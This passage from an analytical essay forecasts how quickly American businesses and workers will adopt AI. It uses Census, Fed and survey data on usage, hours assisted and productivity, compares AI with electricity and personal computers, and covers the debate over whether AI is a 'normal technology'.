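| Executives in four countries, early 2026 | 69% | Nearly 6,000 firms; any active use |
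| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | 1,719 respondents, over a third of them at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue |

The Ramp and McKinsey figures come from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) misleadingly applies Ramp's figure of more than half to all businesses, although Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

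The Census figure is the best guide to the typical business, but most businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers. Even so, 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. This narrow use resembles that of the factories that put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes adoption among workers as "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's summary of the study reports that the share of workers using AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but at least 50% in fewer than 3% of job tasks.

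Businesses have forecast their own adoption of AI well without relying on historical analogies. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The actual rate that followed was slightly higher, at 24.6%.

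If business use of AI keeps growing by about eight percentage points a year, as it did over the past year, it will reach half of businesses in autumn 2029. Adoption often speeds up before the halfway point, but very small firms may have little use for AI. There is about a 60% chance that the Census survey will show at least half of businesses using it by the end of 2030.

### Hours and output

Generative AI assisted about 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The tracker's August figure was 5.3%. AI reached this level about five times as fast as factory motors, which took nearly 20 years to provide a similar share of factory power. But AI's share has risen by only one or two points since late 2024, and at that rate it would take decades to reach half of work hours.

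To estimate the effect on output, Bick and colleagues ask workers in the survey how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. In 2024 the time saved was 1.4% of all work hours, which they converted to a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. By the same conversion, the August 2026 figure of 2.1% implies a gain of about 1.6%, or a little over 0.4 percentage points for each year since ChatGPT's release. However, workers are guessing how long a task would have taken, and they may not spend the time they save on more work.

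American output per hour grew about 2.2% a year from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025, compared with 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. AI probably explains only part of this, since few firms have noticed a gain. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, and those who used AI used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In the Census survey, Tabarrok reports, 95.7% of businesses saw no effect on their employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

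| Measure | Latest American figure | Computers and the internet as a guide | Electricity as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have tried it | 60.8% of adults under 65 | Right about rapid growth, though AI was faster | Wrong; much too slow |
| Regular use | 19% of adults, at least six days a week | Right so far | Wrong; too slow |
| Firms using it in production | About 10% in late 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking | Not yet decided | Right so far |
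| Measured output | Small gains, not clearly due to AI | Right so far about the delay | Right so far about the delay |

The personal computer is the better single precedent for AI, because it spread quickly but output took a long time to rise. Electricity is more useful for explaining that delay. The Bass model does not represent the delay, since it counts a firm as an adopter from its first purchase.

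| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| David, 1990, from electricity: computers will raise productivity late | Technology | Right |
| American businesses, early 2025, from their own plans: about 9% using AI by mid-year | Technology | Right |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, from earlier technologies: AI's transformative effects will take decades | Technology | Not yet decided |
| Executives, 2026, from their own expectations: a 1.4% productivity gain in three years | Technology | Not yet decided |

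American output per hour has grown by about 3% a year for a sustained period only once in the past half-century, in the decade after 1995. There is about a 30% chance that its growth will average at least 3% a year from 2027 to 2031.

### Whether AI can do the work of adoption

All of these forecasts assume that people will do the work of fitting AI into the economy. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, cites an estimate by Jim Wilson of the consultancy Accenture that for every dollar companies spend on technology, they should expect to spend six on the human side of the change. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory or train its manager, an AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, reorganise the work and teach the staff. If it could do most of the work that the six dollars pay for, the slow adoption of electricity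 and computers would be a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI.

Several critics of Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not make them the right reference class. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* rejects even the Industrial Revolution as a comparison, because people could turn to mental work when machines replaced their muscle power, and AI may replace mental work too.

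Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reply that much of the delay has nothing to do with a shortage of labour. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and ask whether drug testing could become quicker. They also argue that AI has improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, such as reorganising a company. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. This second argument could soon be out of date because it depends on what current models can do, but better models wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

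The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors, some of whom expect superintelligence soon, agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until systems existed that could do nearly all human mental work. They also agreed that such systems, if they arrived in the near future, would not be normal. History is little help in forecasting when such systems will arrive.

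If AI is starting to do the work of its own adoption, the first signs should appear in businesses that need little new equipment and few official approvals. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, AI use has reached 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, and in every sector except information, at least 92% of businesses report no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms, which have fewer old routines to replace. But computers and electricity also spread unevenly, so these differences alone cannot show whether AI is driving its own adoption. A sharp rise in the share of work hours that AI assists would be stronger evidence, and by August 2026 there had been no such rise.
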